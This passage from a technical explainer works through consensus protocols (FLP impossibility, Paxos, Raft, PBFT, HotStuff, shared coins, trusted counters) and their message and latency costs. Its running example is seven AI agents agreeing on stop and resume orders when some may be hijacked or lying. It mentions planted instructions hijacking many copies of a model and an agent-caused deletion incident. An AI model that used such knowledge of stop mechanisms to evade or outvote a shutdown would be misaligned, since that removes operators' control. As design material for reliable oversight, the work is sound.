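The original proof of the theorem covered only queries in the database language Datalog. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) proves both directions for a more general model of distributed computation. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extends the result to tasks that permit several outcomes, such as electing a leader. He gives the example of a vote among three people, where two ballots for the same candidate settle the result regardless of the third. If two candidates have one ballot each, election officials can safely announce that there is no majority yet, but they must close the polls before announcing "no majority" as the final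 result. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable decision a commitment. Similarly, a group of agents can confirm a report as soon as enough votes are in, but they must agree on when the vote ended before they can conclude that the report has failed.

A different design can sometimes remove the need for an order. Amazon's shopping cart, one of Hellerstein's examples from 2019, stores deletions as a second list that only grows, so additions and deletions can arrive in any order. Similarly, if every "resume" names the "stop" it cancels, Agents 2 and 7 reach the same state whichever message arrives first. They may still disagree about what happened between the stop and the resume. If Agent 7 removes an old backup at about the time of the stop, the group needs an agreed order to determine whether the removal came before or after the stop.

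Bitcoin uses consensus to put all payments into one order so that nobody can spend the same money twice. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) shows that no such order is necessary if every account has a single owner. The owner decides the order of its own payments, and everyone else checks that the balance is sufficient. The owner sends each payment by a form of reliable broadcast that preserves the order of each sender's messages, and lists the incoming payments it relies on so that recipients process those first.

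If k owners share an account, they need consensus among themselves, but the rest of the system does not. The proof uses the account to reach consensus. Suppose two owners share an account that holds 4 units. Each writes down its proposal, then Owner 1 tries to withdraw 3 units and Owner 2 tries to withdraw 2. Only the first withdrawal can succeed. The remaining balance is 1 if Owner 1 won and 2 if Owner 2 won, so both owners can tell who won and adopt the winner's proposal. Sharing an account is therefore at least as hard as consensus.

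The authority to stop and resume the group resembles such an account. If only Agent 1 can issue these commands, its serial numbers determine their order and reliable broadcast is enough, but nobody can stop the group once Agent 1 has crashed. If Agent 4 has the same authority, the two need consensus with each other, and a group of two cannot tolerate a Byzantine member. In a partially synchronous network, at least four agents would have to share the authority to tolerate one Byzantine member.

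### Why no protocol can guarantee a decision

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, proves that no protocol without random choices can guarantee a decision when message delays have no limit and agents have no synchronised clocks. Under these conditions, agents cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. The result holds even if every message arrives exactly once, no agent lies, at most one agent crashes, and only one agent must eventually decide.

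In the proof, a situation is "bivalent" if the group could still decide either way, depending on which messages arrive first. The first step is to show that at least one starting situation is bivalent. Starting situations can be arranged in a row so that all seven agents favour "continue" in the first, one agent switches at each step, and all seven favour "stop" in the last. By validity, the first must lead to "continue" and the last to "stop". If none were bivalent, two neighbours in the row would lead to different decisions although they differed only in one agent's preference, say Agent 5's. But if Agent 5 crashes before it sends anything, the other six cannot tell the two situations apart, so they must decide the same in both, which is a contradiction.

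The next step is to show that the network can always deliver a waiting message and still leave the decision open. Suppose this were false for some message to Agent 5, so that delivering it would settle the decision no matter how long the network delayed it. Then at some moment, delivering the message immediately would lead to "continue", while delivering it after one more event would lead to "stop", or the reverse.

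If the extra event happens at another agent, say Agent 2, both orders of the two events lead to the same situation, which cannot be settled as both "continue" and "stop". If the extra event happens at Agent 5, suppose Agent 5 goes quiet at this moment. The other six must decide without it, because it may have crashed. But Agent 5 may only be slow. When it resumes, either sequence of events is still possible, one leading to "continue" and the other to "stop", even though the others have already decided.

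A network with sufficiently unlucky timing can therefore deliver every message, always taking the oldest first, and still keep the group undecided forever. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) constructs this endless run without any agent crashing. The other agents still cannot wait for Agent 5, because it might have crashed. Fischer and colleagues also show that consensus is possible when some agents crash before the start, as long as a majority are alive at the start and none crash later.

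*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* (Aspnes, 2018) lists the ways around this result. Most working systems assume partial synchrony and reach a decision once the network delivers messages within a time limit. Others use random choices, so endless runs remain possible but have probability zero. The paper also lists failure detectors, which often rely on timeouts, and shared memory with special operations.

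For partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues used the pattern that most later protocols follow. An agent finds a value that is acceptable given what the others have reported, and asks them to adopt it. It decides on that value once so many have agreed to it that no other value can become acceptable.

### Paxos and Raft

Agents that run for months need to agree on many decisions. They can keep a numbered log and use consensus to fill each position, for example with "stop" at position 12 and "revoke Agent 6's credentials" at position 13. Every agent carries out the entries in order. If all agents start in the same state, and an entry always has the same effect in the same state, their states remain identical. This method is called state machine replication. In Hellerstein's terms, the log contains all the necessary commitments, and any further coordination between the copies is wasted. Language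 models do not reliably respond to the same input in the same way, so the entries must be exact commands for ordinary programs.

Paxos, which Leslie Lamport first submitted for publication in 1989, fills the log in spite of crashes and needs n = 2f + 1 agents, with a majority as the quorum, here four of the seven. One agent leads at a time, and each new leader takes a higher term number than the last. For one position in the log, the protocol works as follows:

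1. The new leader asks the others to ignore all leaders with lower term numbers and to report any value they have already accepted for this position.
2. Once four agents have answered, counting the leader, it takes the reported value with the highest term number. If there is none, it can choose a value itself.
3. It asks everyone to accept this value. The value is decided once four agents have accepted it.

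Suppose Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 have accepted "stop" and Agent 1, the leader, crashes before announcing the decision. Agent 5 takes over and needs answers from four agents. At least one answer comes from Agent 2, 3 or 4, so Agent 5 learns about "stop" and has to propose it again. If two agents both try to lead, they can keep interrupting each other, which delays the decision but cannot produce two different decisions.

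Raft, a protocol from 2013, gives the same protection, and engineers find it easier to implement. Agents vote only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as their own, so a new leader already holds every decided entry.

Both protocols fail if the leader lies. In Paxos, a faulty Agent 1 can ask Agents 2, 3 and 4 to accept "stop" and Agents 5, 6 and 7 to accept "resume". If Agent 1 accepts both, each value has four of the seven acceptances. The two majorities overlap only in Agent 1, and the proof relied on that agent being honest. The attack is easier in Raft, because the other agents rely on the leader to tell them which entries are decided. Agent 1 can tell Agent 2 that position 12 holds "stop" and Agent 7 that it holds "resume".

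### PBFT, step by step

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol, usually known as PBFT, that withstands a lying leader. It needs n = 3f + 1 agents, and its safety never depends on how long messages take. Castro and Liskov criticise earlier systems that excluded slow members. An attacker could delay honest members' messages until the group expelled them, which is generally easier than taking control of a member. This danger seems especially relevant to agents that sometimes think for minutes.

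A view is one leader's term. Suppose L leads A, B and C. Then n = 4, f = 1 and a quorum is three. The operator sends L a signed request to stop.

1. Pre-prepare: L assigns the request a position in the log, say 12, and sends a signed proposal to A, B and C. They accept it only if the signatures are valid, L leads the current view, and they have not accepted a different proposal for position 12 in this view. The number must also lie within a permitted range, so that a faulty leader cannot use up the numbers by skipping far ahead.
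2. Prepare: each agent that accepts the proposal sends a prepare vote to all the others. An agent has "prepared" the request once it holds L's proposal and 2f matching votes from agents other than L. Here that means two votes, and its own counts.
3. Commit: an agent that has prepared the request sends everyone a commit vote. Once it has 2f + 1 matching commit votes, here three including its own, it carries out the request, provided that it has already carried out all earlier entries.

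Each agent then replies to the operator, who waits for f + 1 identical replies so that at least one comes from a correct agent.

The prepare votes prevent correct agents from preparing different requests for the same position in one view. If two requests were prepared, each would have votes from a set of three agents. By the earlier quorum argument, the two sets would share a correct agent that had voted for both requests, which a correct agent does not do.

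#### Why one round of votes is not enough

Suppose the agents act as soon as they have prepared a request, and L is faulty. L proposes "stop" for position 12 to A and B, and "resume" for the same position to C. A and B vote for "stop", and C votes for "resume". A receives B's vote and counts three agents supporting "stop", including L and itself, so A stops. The network then cuts A off before its vote reaches B, so B counts only two, L and itself.

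B and C time out and replace the leader with B, which is next in line. B cannot wait for all four agents, because one may have crashed, so it proceeds with reports from itself, C and L. B reports a vote for "stop", C reports a vote for "resume", and L claims to have supported "resume". B can't tell from these reports what A did. A may have acted on "stop" with the support of L and B, or on "resume" with the support of L and C, or it may not have acted at all. If B proposes "resume", then B, C and L can approve it, and B and C resume work although A has stopped.

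With the commit round, A cannot act yet. It has prepared "stop", but it needs three commit votes and can get only its own and L's. B can safely propose either order, because no correct agent has acted.

Now suppose A did receive three commit votes for "stop". At least two came from correct agents, here A and B, and both hold the prepare votes as proof. Any three agents that report to a new leader must include A or B, so the new leader learns that the group may have acted on "stop" and must propose it again. No proof for "resume" can exist from the same view. The first round therefore prevents a conflicting decision under the same leader, and the second ensures that the next leader learns of any earlier decision.

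#### Changing the leader

Bracha's broadcast from the previous section also has two rounds of votes, but a faulty sender can leave everyone waiting forever. PBFT adds a way to replace the leader:

1. An agent starts a timer when it knows of a request that it has not yet carried out. If the timer expires, it stops taking part in the current view and sends everyone a signed view-change message, with proof of every request it has prepared since the last confirmed checkpoint.
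2. The next leader in a fixed rotation collects these messages from 2f + 1 agents, including itself. For each position, it selects the prepared request from the most recent view. If nobody has prepared a request for a position, it fills the gap with an entry that does nothing.
3. It sends its selection to everyone, together with the view-change messages. The others repeat the calculation and reject the new leader if their result differs. The selected requests then go through all three phases again.

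The group makes no progress if it keeps replacing leaders too early, so the time agents wait before replacing a leader doubles with each unsuccessful change. An agent joins a leader change before its own timer expires if f + 1 others have asked for one, because at least one of them is correct. Up to f faulty agents can't force a change by themselves unless one of them is the leader, and the rotation allows at most f faulty leaders in a row.

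#### Values that differ between agents

Suppose a stop order must record the exact time it took effect. If each agent reads its own clock, their states diverge. Castro and Liskov let the leader propose the time and put it through the same voting. A faulty leader can still send everyone the same wrong time, so the agents need a fixed rule for rejecting implausible values. Alternatively, the leader collects signed proposals from 2f + 1 agents and everyone takes the median. With seven agents, the leader collects five clock readings, of which at most two are faulty, so the median lies within the range of the correct readings.

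### HotStuff: votes collected into certificates

In PBFT every agent sends its votes to every other agent. HotStuff, a protocol from 2019, uses the same quorums, but agents send their signed votes only to the leader. The leader combines votes from 2f + 1 agents into a certificate and sends it to everyone to start the next round. This greatly reduces the number of messages, but each round takes two message delays instead of one, because the votes go to the leader and the certificate comes back.

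Certificates are also useful in later investigations. To save time, Castro and Liskov use signatures only for changes of leader. In normal operation they use authentication codes, which an agent cannot use to prove to an outsider who sent a message. An investigator with only one PBFT agent's records would therefore have to trust that agent, whereas anyone with the public keys can check a HotStuff certificate.

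Replacing the leader is also simpler in HotStuff. A new leader in PBFT has to pass on a bundle of view-change messages to justify its choice, while a new leader in HotStuff presents only the most recent certificate it has received. With only two rounds of votes, this could block the group. Suppose L sends the first certificate for "stop" to A alone and then falls silent. A votes on it and then refuses to support anything else, since the others may have decided on "stop". B takes over without having heard from A, so it does not know about the certificate and proposes "resume". L stays silent and A refuses, so B has only two votes, its own and C's.

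HotStuff therefore adds a third round. An agent commits itself in this way only after seeing a second certificate, which proves that at least f + 1 correct agents hold the first one. Any 2f + 1 agents that report to a new leader include at least one of these, so B would learn about "stop" and propose it. B can also continue as soon as it has heard from three agents, without waiting for slower ones that might have important information. Later variants need only two rounds in the normal case.

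HotStuff still depends on a leader. A faulty leader can withhold a certificate, and the other replicas must then wait for a timeout before they replace the leader.

### Deciding with a shared coin

An attacker who can delay messages selectively can slow down each leader of PBFT or HotStuff in turn and prevent a decision for as long as the attack lasts. Randomised protocols can work without leaders and timeouts. The earliest for this setting, by Michael Ben-Or, shows the idea most simply when agents can only crash. Aspnes describes it for any number of crashes below n/2. With seven agents, of which up to two may crash, each round has two stages:

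1. Every agent sends its current preference, "stop" or "continue", to all agents and waits for five preferences, including its own. If at least four are the same, it sends everyone a message that ratifies this value. Otherwise it sends a blank.
2. Every agent waits for five of these second messages. If three or more ratify a value, it decides on that value. If one or two do, it takes the value as its preference for the next round. If all five are blank, it tosses a coin for its next preference.

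Two values cannot both be ratified in one round, because each would need four of the seven preferences. If Agent 2 decides on "stop" after seeing three ratifications, every other agent sees at least one of them, because each agent misses at most two messages. All agents therefore prefer "stop" in the next round, and those that have not yet decided choose it in that round.

The weak point is that each agent tosses its own coin. If all seven agents toss, they all get the same result with a probability of only 1 in 64, and the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the group. Michael Rabin's solution was a shared coin, which gives every agent the same random result. If no agent has seen a ratified value, everyone follows the coin, so they all agree. If some have adopted "stop" because it was ratified, the coin matches them with a probability of one half. On average,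 everyone has the same preference after about two tosses, however large the group is.

This calculation assumes that nobody knows the coin toss result too early. An attacker who knew that the coin would show "continue" could rearrange the remaining messages so that "stop" is ratified, and do the same in every round. A common remedy is to split a signing key among the agents so that f + 1 of them must cooperate to sign the round number, and to derive the coin from that signature. The f faulty agents cannot produce the signature alone, and correct agents contribute only when they reach the end of the round. The key shares must be distributed beforehand. Rabin relied on a trusted dealer for his coin, and later protocols replaced the dealer with more communication.

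Byzantine agents could send different preferences to different recipients, so versions for n = 3f + 1 add checks on the votes, such as sending each one through reliable broadcast. All these protocols guarantee safety, and only the time until the decision is random. Aspnes explains that designers cannot make agreement probabilistic in the same way, because a disagreement would happen after a finite number of coin tosses and its probability therefore could not be zero.

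### Trusted counters

Tolerating f Byzantine agents requires 3f + 1 members instead of 2f + 1 because Byzantine agents can equivocate. Special hardware can prevent equivocation. Each agent gets a small protected module with a signing key and a counter. The module signs every outgoing message together with the next number and never reuses a number. Recipients process each agent's messages in numerical order and wait if one is missing.

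Suppose L leads a group of only three agents: L, A and B. L wants to send "stop" to A and "resume" to B, both for position 12 of the log. L's module signs "stop" with counter value 40 and "resume" with 41. When B receives message 41, it sees that message 40 is missing and does not act. Once B obtains message 40, from L or from A, it knows that L proposed "stop" first. L can withhold message 40 from B, but then L appears to have crashed, and the others can replace it.

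The quorums can then be smaller. With n = 2f + 1 agents, two quorums of f + 1 may share only one member. That member may be faulty, but it cannot have voted differently in the two quorums. MinBFT, a protocol from 2013, uses such counters to run a version of PBFT with 2f + 1 agents and one fewer round of votes. Seven agents could then tolerate three Byzantine members instead of two.

The table in the first section gives f < n/3 for consensus under partial synchrony, even with signatures. The counter does not contradict this bound, because it changes what a faulty agent can do. In the example of six agents in three pairs, the faulty pair signed one vote for each side. With trusted counters, the side that received the second vote would have seen a gap in the numbering where the first vote was missing.

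The group now has to trust that the manufacturer built the modules correctly, that nobody can extract a key, and that a counter doesn't return to an earlier value when someone restarts the machine from a backup. Researchers have extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used protected environment, more than once. A single broken module can lead seven agents with quorums of four to conflicting decisions, because two quorums may overlap only in the agent that owns it. PBFT with seven agents would withstand this attack even if a second agent were also compromised. If all the modules come from one manufacturer, a single flaw may break all of them. Like signatures, the modules don't prevent an agent from sending false content.

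### Protocols in use

In 2025 and 2026, crash-tolerant protocols are still the standard inside companies, where one organisation controls all the servers. Kubernetes, the most common system for managing programs in the cloud, keeps its configuration in etcd, a store that runs Raft. Apache Kafka, which passes messages between programs, completed its move to a Raft variant with version 4.0 in March 2025.

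Byzantine protocols are used mostly in blockchains, whose members do not trust each other. A blog post also called *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) describes PBFT as the ancestor of most of these protocols.

| Family | Group size for f faults | Faults seven members tolerate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxos and Raft | 2f + 1 | 3 crashes | etcd, Kafka |
| PBFT and relatives | 3f + 1 | 2 Byzantine | CometBFT, Hyperledger Fabric 3 |
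| HotStuff and relatives | 3f + 1 | 2 Byzantine | Aptos |
| Graph-based protocols | 3f + 1 | 2 Byzantine | Sui |
| Trusted counters | 2f + 1 | 3 Byzantine, if the modules hold | MinBFT, mainly in research |

In graph-based protocols, all members propose batches of requests at the same time, and each batch refers to earlier ones. Every member then computes the same order from the graph these references form, so no single leader has to handle all the work.

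A company can run the log on four separate servers with ordinary software and keep its seven AI agents out of the voting group. The agents are then only clients, which submit requests and read the result. Castro and Liskov show that PBFT keeps its copies consistent no matter how many clients are faulty. Seven hijacked agents could fill the log with false reports, but they could not make two correct servers disagree about its contents. The limit of one Byzantine fault would then apply to the servers, which run no language model and do not treat any text as instructions.

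## What agreement costs in messages, seconds and model calls

Seven agents using PBFT exchange 84 messages to put one stop order into their log, and the decision takes at least three message delays. A thousand agents would exchange almost two million messages for the same order. Part of this overhead comes from PBFT's design, but no protocol can eliminate all of it.

### Why some runs need f + 1 rounds

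Dolev–Strong takes f + 1 rounds, which is the worst-case minimum for any synchronous protocol without random choices. This minimum holds even if agents can only crash, because each crash can hide a piece of information for one more round.

Suppose f = 1 and all seven agents have to decide after a single round, in which they tell each other their preferences. As in the proof by Fischer and colleagues, two starting situations differ only in one agent's preference, say Agent 5's, but lead to different decisions if nobody crashes. Now Agent 5 sends its preference to Agent 2 and crashes before reaching anyone else. Agent 2 has heard from everybody, so it decides as it would in a run without crashes. The others receive the same messages in both situations, so in one of them they disagree with Agent 2. A second round would help, because Agent 2 could pass on what it heard. But if f = 2, Agent 2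 can also crash after telling only one other agent, and the same problem returns a round later.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives the full proof, in which an adversary crashes one agent per round to keep the outcome open until the end of round f − 1. The adversary can then use its last crash to stop the agents from deciding in round f. Random choices make these long runs exponentially unlikely but don't eliminate them.

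With 100 agents and f = 33, the worst case is at least 34 rounds. Most runs have far fewer faults than the protocol allows for. If k agents actually fail in a run, the lower bound is the smaller of k + 2 and f + 1 (Decentralized Thoughts, 2024). (In one variant of the crash model, it is one round lower when k = f − 1.) The 100 agents therefore need at least two rounds even if none fail. In the example, Agent 2 saw no sign of a crash, but deciding at once was still unsafe.

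### Why the number of messages grows with the square of f

In the 1980s, Dolev and Reischuk proved that the number of messages must grow at least as fast as the square of f if the protocol makes no random choices. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) outlines the proof, which works by finding an agent that receives very few messages and cutting it off.

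Suppose a coordinator broadcasts an order to 30 other agents, and f = 10. An agent that receives no messages must still decide, and at least 15 of the 30 have the same default decision, say "stop". The attacker takes control of five of these 15. These five follow the protocol, except that they send each other nothing and each ignores the first five messages it receives. The coordinator is correct and orders "continue", so all correct agents continue.

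If the correct agents send these five no more than 25 messages in total, at least one of the five, say Agent 9, receives at most five messages and ignores them all. In a second run, Agent 9 is correct, and the attacker instead controls the agents that sent it those messages, at most five, and makes them withhold only those messages. With the other four from the original group, the attacker controls at most nine agents, which is within the limit. The remaining agents notice no difference between the two runs, so they continue, while Agent 9 stops because it has received no messages.

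A correct protocol must therefore send the five agents more than 25 messages, or more than (f/2)² in general. That is at least two messages for f = 2 and almost 28,000 for f = 333. Every agent must also receive a message, so *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (2026) gives a combined bound that grows with f² + n. Signatures don't lower this bound, because the attacker in the proof suppresses messages but never forges them. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023) proves that the quadratic bound holds for every nontrivial agreement task, including weaker forms of agreement.

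### The best case: two or three message delays

Worst cases are rare if the sender or leader is usually correct. Abraham, Nayak and colleagues (2021), in *Good-case Latency of Byzantine Broadcast*, define good-case latency as the time until all correct agents have decided, given a correct sender but allowing the other faulty agents to do their worst. With signatures and partial synchrony, and a network that is already delivering messages on time, they prove that the optimum is

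- two message delays if n ≥ 5f − 1,
- three message delays if 3f + 1 ≤ n ≤ 5f − 2.

Seven agents with f = 2 need three message delays to agree, which PBFT achieves. Agreeing in two delays would require either nine agents or reducing f to 1 with seven.

Two delays allow time for a proposal and one round of votes. As in the previous section, the difficulty comes when a new leader has to find out whether any agent has already acted. Suppose Agents 1 and 6 are faulty, and Agent 1 is the leader. It proposes "stop" to Agents 2, 3 and 4, and "resume" to Agents 5 and 7. Agent 2 counts five votes for "stop", including those of both faulty agents, and stops. Agent 2 then loses its connection to the other agents.

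Agent 3 takes over. It sees two contradictory proposals signed by Agent 1, so it knows Agent 1 is faulty and ignores its report. It can wait for reports from five of the remaining six agents, including itself, since one more may be faulty. Agents 3 and 4 report "stop", Agents 5 and 7 report "resume", and Agent 6 falsely reports "resume". Agent 3 can't tell whether Agent 2 has stopped or resumed. With nine agents and a quorum of seven, at least four of the seven reports would come from correct agents that voted for the decided order, so the majority would match that order.

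For a group of four with f = 1, 3f + 1 and 5f − 1 are both 4, so two delays are enough. In the previous section, one round of votes failed in a group of four because B replaced the faulty leader L without waiting for A. But the two proposals that L signed prove that L is the one faulty agent, so A must be correct and B can safely wait for its report. PBFT doesn't use this evidence, so it needs the extra round.

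Seven agents with f = 2 can also decide in two delays if no more than one of them fails. If two fail, the group stays safe but may take longer. *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus (Extended Version)* (2021) shows that a group needs 3f + 2k − 1 agents to decide in two delays with up to k actual faults, which for f = 2 means seven agents when k = 1 and nine when k = 2.

In a synchronous network, the best case depends on whether the agents have to wait for the full limit Δ or only for the actual delay, which is usually much shorter. Suppose Δ is ten seconds but messages really take a tenth of a second. For seven agents, Abraham and colleagues' results give the following best cases:

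| Faults tolerated | Best case with a correct sender | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f = 2 | two actual delays | 0.2 s |
| f = 3 | Δ plus one actual delay, if all start together | 10.1 s |
| f = 6 | at least 6Δ | 60 s |

The third fault costs the group about ten seconds on every order, even if nobody is faulty.

### Message counts for four protocols

The next table counts every message from one agent to another when the sender or leader is correct and all agents take part.

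| Protocol | Messages | n = 4 | n = 7 | n = 31 | n = 100 | Message delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracha's broadcast | (n − 1)(2n + 1) | 27 | 90 | 1,890 | 19,899 | 3 |
| PBFT | 2n(n − 1) | 24 | 84 | 1,860 | 19,800 | 3 |
| HotStuff | about 7(n − 1) | 21 | 42 | 210 | 693 | 7 |
| Gossip | about n ln n | 6 | 14 | 106 | 461 | about 12 rounds for n = 100 |

In Bracha's protocol, the sender sends n − 1 messages, then every agent sends an ECHO and a READY to the n − 1 others. In PBFT, the leader sends n − 1 proposals, the other n − 1 agents each send n − 1 prepare votes, and all n agents each send n − 1 commit votes. The HotStuff figure follows from *Bottlenecks in Blockchain Consensus Protocols* (2021), which describes a leader that sends a message to everyone four times and collects votes three times in between.

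Each figure leaves out some traffic. Bracha's covers one broadcast by one sender, so seven agents that each broadcast a report need 630 messages. PBFT's excludes the client's request, up to n replies and occasional checkpoints. HotStuff's excludes the messages that inform a new leader of the group's progress. It also assumes that the leader can combine many signatures into one. Otherwise, every certificate contains 2f + 1 signatures and the amount of data still grows with n². The gossip figure covers only the period until the last agent has the message, but the agents don't know when that happens, so in practice they keep sending.

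The table shows the number of messages but not their length. PBFT sends each request separately and votes on a short fingerprint of it, so a long incident report doesn't have to be repeated in all 84 messages.

HotStuff's count grows linearly with n, which is consistent with the quadratic bound because the bound concerns the worst case. In that case, up to f leaders in a row may fail, and each new leader requires about another 7(n − 1) messages. The figures for PBFT and HotStuff apply only after the network has stabilized. Before then, any protocol for partial synchrony may have to send an unlimited number of messages.

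For seven agents, the difference between 84 and 42 messages hardly matters, and PBFT's three message delays are more attractive than HotStuff's seven. For 100 agents, HotStuff's lower message count becomes useful. Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), in *HotStuff*, ran their protocol on more than 100 servers and found its speed comparable to that of BFT-SMaRt, an established system in the PBFT tradition. Kang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *HotStuff-1*, cut two message delays from the earlier HotStuff-2 by having agents send clients an early confirmation after one phase.

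### Costs that follow the actual number of faults

A group of n = 1,000 agents that plans for f = 333 faulty ones may have only k = 2. *From Few to Many Faults* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols whose message and round counts depend mainly on k. The number of messages grows with n(k + 1) and the number of rounds with k + 1. The protocols need signatures and tolerate f < n/2 in synchronous networks and f < n/3 under partial synchrony, the best possible limits. In the example, n(k + 1) is 3,000, while f² is about 111,000. Both are growth rates that leave out constant factors, so they don't show whether seven agents would need fewer messages than PBFT's 84.

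Constantinescu and colleagues also argue that designers should choose the number of faults to tolerate, f, separately from the group size, n. An attacker may find it easier to take over 1,000 of 3,001 machines than 2,000 of 10,000, although the second is a smaller fraction. If f is much smaller than n, the number of messages can grow roughly as n + fk, ignoring logarithmic factors. The argument assumes that each additional machine takes effort to compromise, which is doubtful if one planted instruction can hijack many copies of the same model.

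Such savings are impossible in asynchronous networks. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that the expected number of messages grows at least as fast as n + f², even in runs where no agent is faulty.

These protocols decide only between two values, such as "stop" and "continue". *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends them to long values. All agents first send fingerprints of their values to a smaller group, whose size is proportional to f. This group decides and passes on the result. Only agents that don't already hold the chosen value need it in full, and the protocol guarantees that their number is at most proportional to f. If 1,000 agents must confirm that they hold the same large log file, and f is 10, the network carries the file a few dozen times at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors, instead of 1,000 times.

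### From message delays to seconds

Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, measured SwiftPaxos, a fast crash-tolerant protocol, on servers spread over distant locations. At a load of 20,000 commands per second, a command took 196 milliseconds on average and 298 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, with both figures averaged over groups of 5, 9 and 13 servers. They then used AI agents to design a new protocol, which reduced the average by 12% when half of the commands were writes, though its slowest commands took longer.

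SwiftPaxos doesn't tolerate Byzantine faults, so these figures are only a starting point for PBFT. If 196 milliseconds is roughly one round trip, a single message takes about 100 milliseconds. PBFT's three delays then take 0.3 seconds, or 0.5 seconds with the client's request and the reply. HotStuff takes 0.7 seconds, or 0.9 seconds with the request and reply. The real figures may be somewhat higher, because a quorum of five out of seven has to include a more distant server than a majority of four.

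Within one data centre, a message usually takes less than a millisecond. If each message takes half a millisecond, PBFT would need 2.5 milliseconds from request to reply, plus computing time. Even on 1999 hardware, Castro and Liskov found that a file server running PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one without copies. The network is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for a group of seven agents.

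### Calling a language model at every step

The seven agents could let ordinary code check signatures, count votes and send replies. The delays become much longer if each agent instead passes every incoming message to its language model and asks what to do next.

*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) measured how long one model waits for a text message from another. The receiving model could skip the message when it was already confident of its answer. With two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it skipped 68% of the messages and saved an average of 419 milliseconds per question, so each skipped message would have taken roughly 0.6 seconds. These small models ran on dedicated graphics processors. A large model that reasons at length before answering can easily take ten seconds.

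In recent work, Burgelin and colleagues estimate that running their AI agents for about 24 hours cost $198.69. The agents used 778 million tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for, so the cost was about 26 cents per million tokens. Many of these tokens were probably repeated input, which providers usually sell at a discount, so new text may cost several times as much.

The following table applies these figures to one PBFT decision by seven agents, with an assumed 3,000 tokens per call. The times exclude network delay.

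| Use of the model | Calls | Calls in sequence | Time at 0.6 s per call | Time at 10 s per call | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: code checks a signed order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each agent's model judges the request once, code does the rest | 7 | 1 | 0.6 s | 10 s | 21,000 | $0.005 |
| Once per agent and phase | 21 | 4 | 2.4 s | 40 s | 63,000 | $0.016 |
| Once per incoming message | 85 | at least 9 | 5.4 s | 90 s | 255,000 | $0.065 |

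The 85 calls in the last row are one for each of the 84 messages in the earlier table and one for the client's request. Only nine of them, made one after another, delay the decision. The leader's model reads the request, and then another agent's model reads the proposal, the prepare votes it needs from three others and the commit votes it needs from four.

For a stop order, a few cents are negligible, but a 90-second delay matters because the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. For routine entries, the money matters too, because a log that gains one entry per second would cost about $5,600 a day if the models read every message. With 100 agents, a single decision would take 19,801 calls and cost about $15.

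The second design makes sense for a report that needs judgement, such as whether a series of deletions looks legitimate. The models can all examine the report at the same time, and the group can decide once five have answered. Counting the votes requires no judgement, and using a model for it also risks a miscount.

### What a faulty leader adds

All these times assume a correct leader, and a silent one adds the length of the timeout. In the two-delay protocol of Abraham, Nayak and colleagues, agents give up on a leader after 4Δ. For a worldwide group in which code handles the messages, Δ might be half a second, so a silent leader adds two seconds. If the next leader is also faulty and the timeout doubles, as in PBFT, the total delay is six seconds.

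If models read the messages and Δ therefore has to be 30 seconds, the first silent leader delays agreement by two minutes and the second by another four. This is another reason to keep models out of the message handling, because the timeout can then be short even if the models are slow.

Replacing a leader also takes messages. Yin and colleagues state that this communication grows in proportion to n in HotStuff and to n³ in BFT-SMaRt, so BFT-SMaRt needs much more communication just when part of a large group has failed.

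A faulty leader can also cause delay by sending each proposal just before the timeout would trigger. In HotStuff-1, Kang and colleagues counter this with slotting, which lets a leader complete as many decisions as the network allows before its timer expires, instead of making one proposal per term. An honest leader can then catch up on work that a slow one has held back.

### Batching and committees

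Under heavy load, a PBFT leader can collect several requests and run the protocol once for all of them. If seven agents decide on 100 log entries at once, they use 84 messages in total, less than one per entry. The first entry has to wait for the others, though, so a stop order should bypass the queue. HotStuff uses a related method called pipelining, in which one message to all agents serves as a different phase for each of four consecutive proposals. According to *Bottlenecks in Blockchain Consensus Protocols*, this increases throughput fourfold. Each proposal still has to go through all its phases.

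Very large groups can leave the decision to a committee. In the simplest version, which Abraham, Chan and colleagues describe, a random draw selects the members. They run any agreement protocol among themselves and send the result to the other agents, who accept what the majority of the committee reports. If 31 out of 1,000 agents form the committee, they need 1,860 messages to run PBFT and about 30,000 to inform the rest. Running PBFT in the whole group would take almost two million.

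A random committee may contain more faulty members than it can tolerate. If 200 of the 1,000 agents are faulty, the probability of this is about 3% for a committee of 31, which tolerates ten. For a committee of 100, which tolerates 33, the probability falls to about 0.04%, but the number of messages rises to about 110,000.

An attacker who can hijack agents during the run may wait until the members are drawn and then attack them. Abraham, Chan and colleagues present a protocol in which agents find out privately whether they may speak, so the attacker learns which agents are speaking only when they send their messages. This works only if the attacker can't delete messages that have already been sent. Otherwise, they prove, the expected number of messages must again grow with f², even with random choices. An attacker who controls the gateway through which all the agents communicate could delete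 sent messages.

Constantinescu and colleagues avoid the random draw by placing every agent in several overlapping committees, according to a fixed plan that the attacker may know. The number of agents whose committees all contain a corrupted member is at most a constant multiple of the number corrupted, whichever agents the attacker corrupts. Mathematicians have proved that such efficient plans exist, but not how to construct one, and the plans that computers can quickly construct require more messages.

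## What happens when language models carry out the agreement themselves

In all the protocols described so far, fixed rules determine which message an agent sends next. Several recent experiments drop these rules and ask language models to reach agreement by talking to each other. The models choose what to propose, whom to believe and when to stop. They often fail at tasks that a few lines of code would solve.

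### Agreeing on a number

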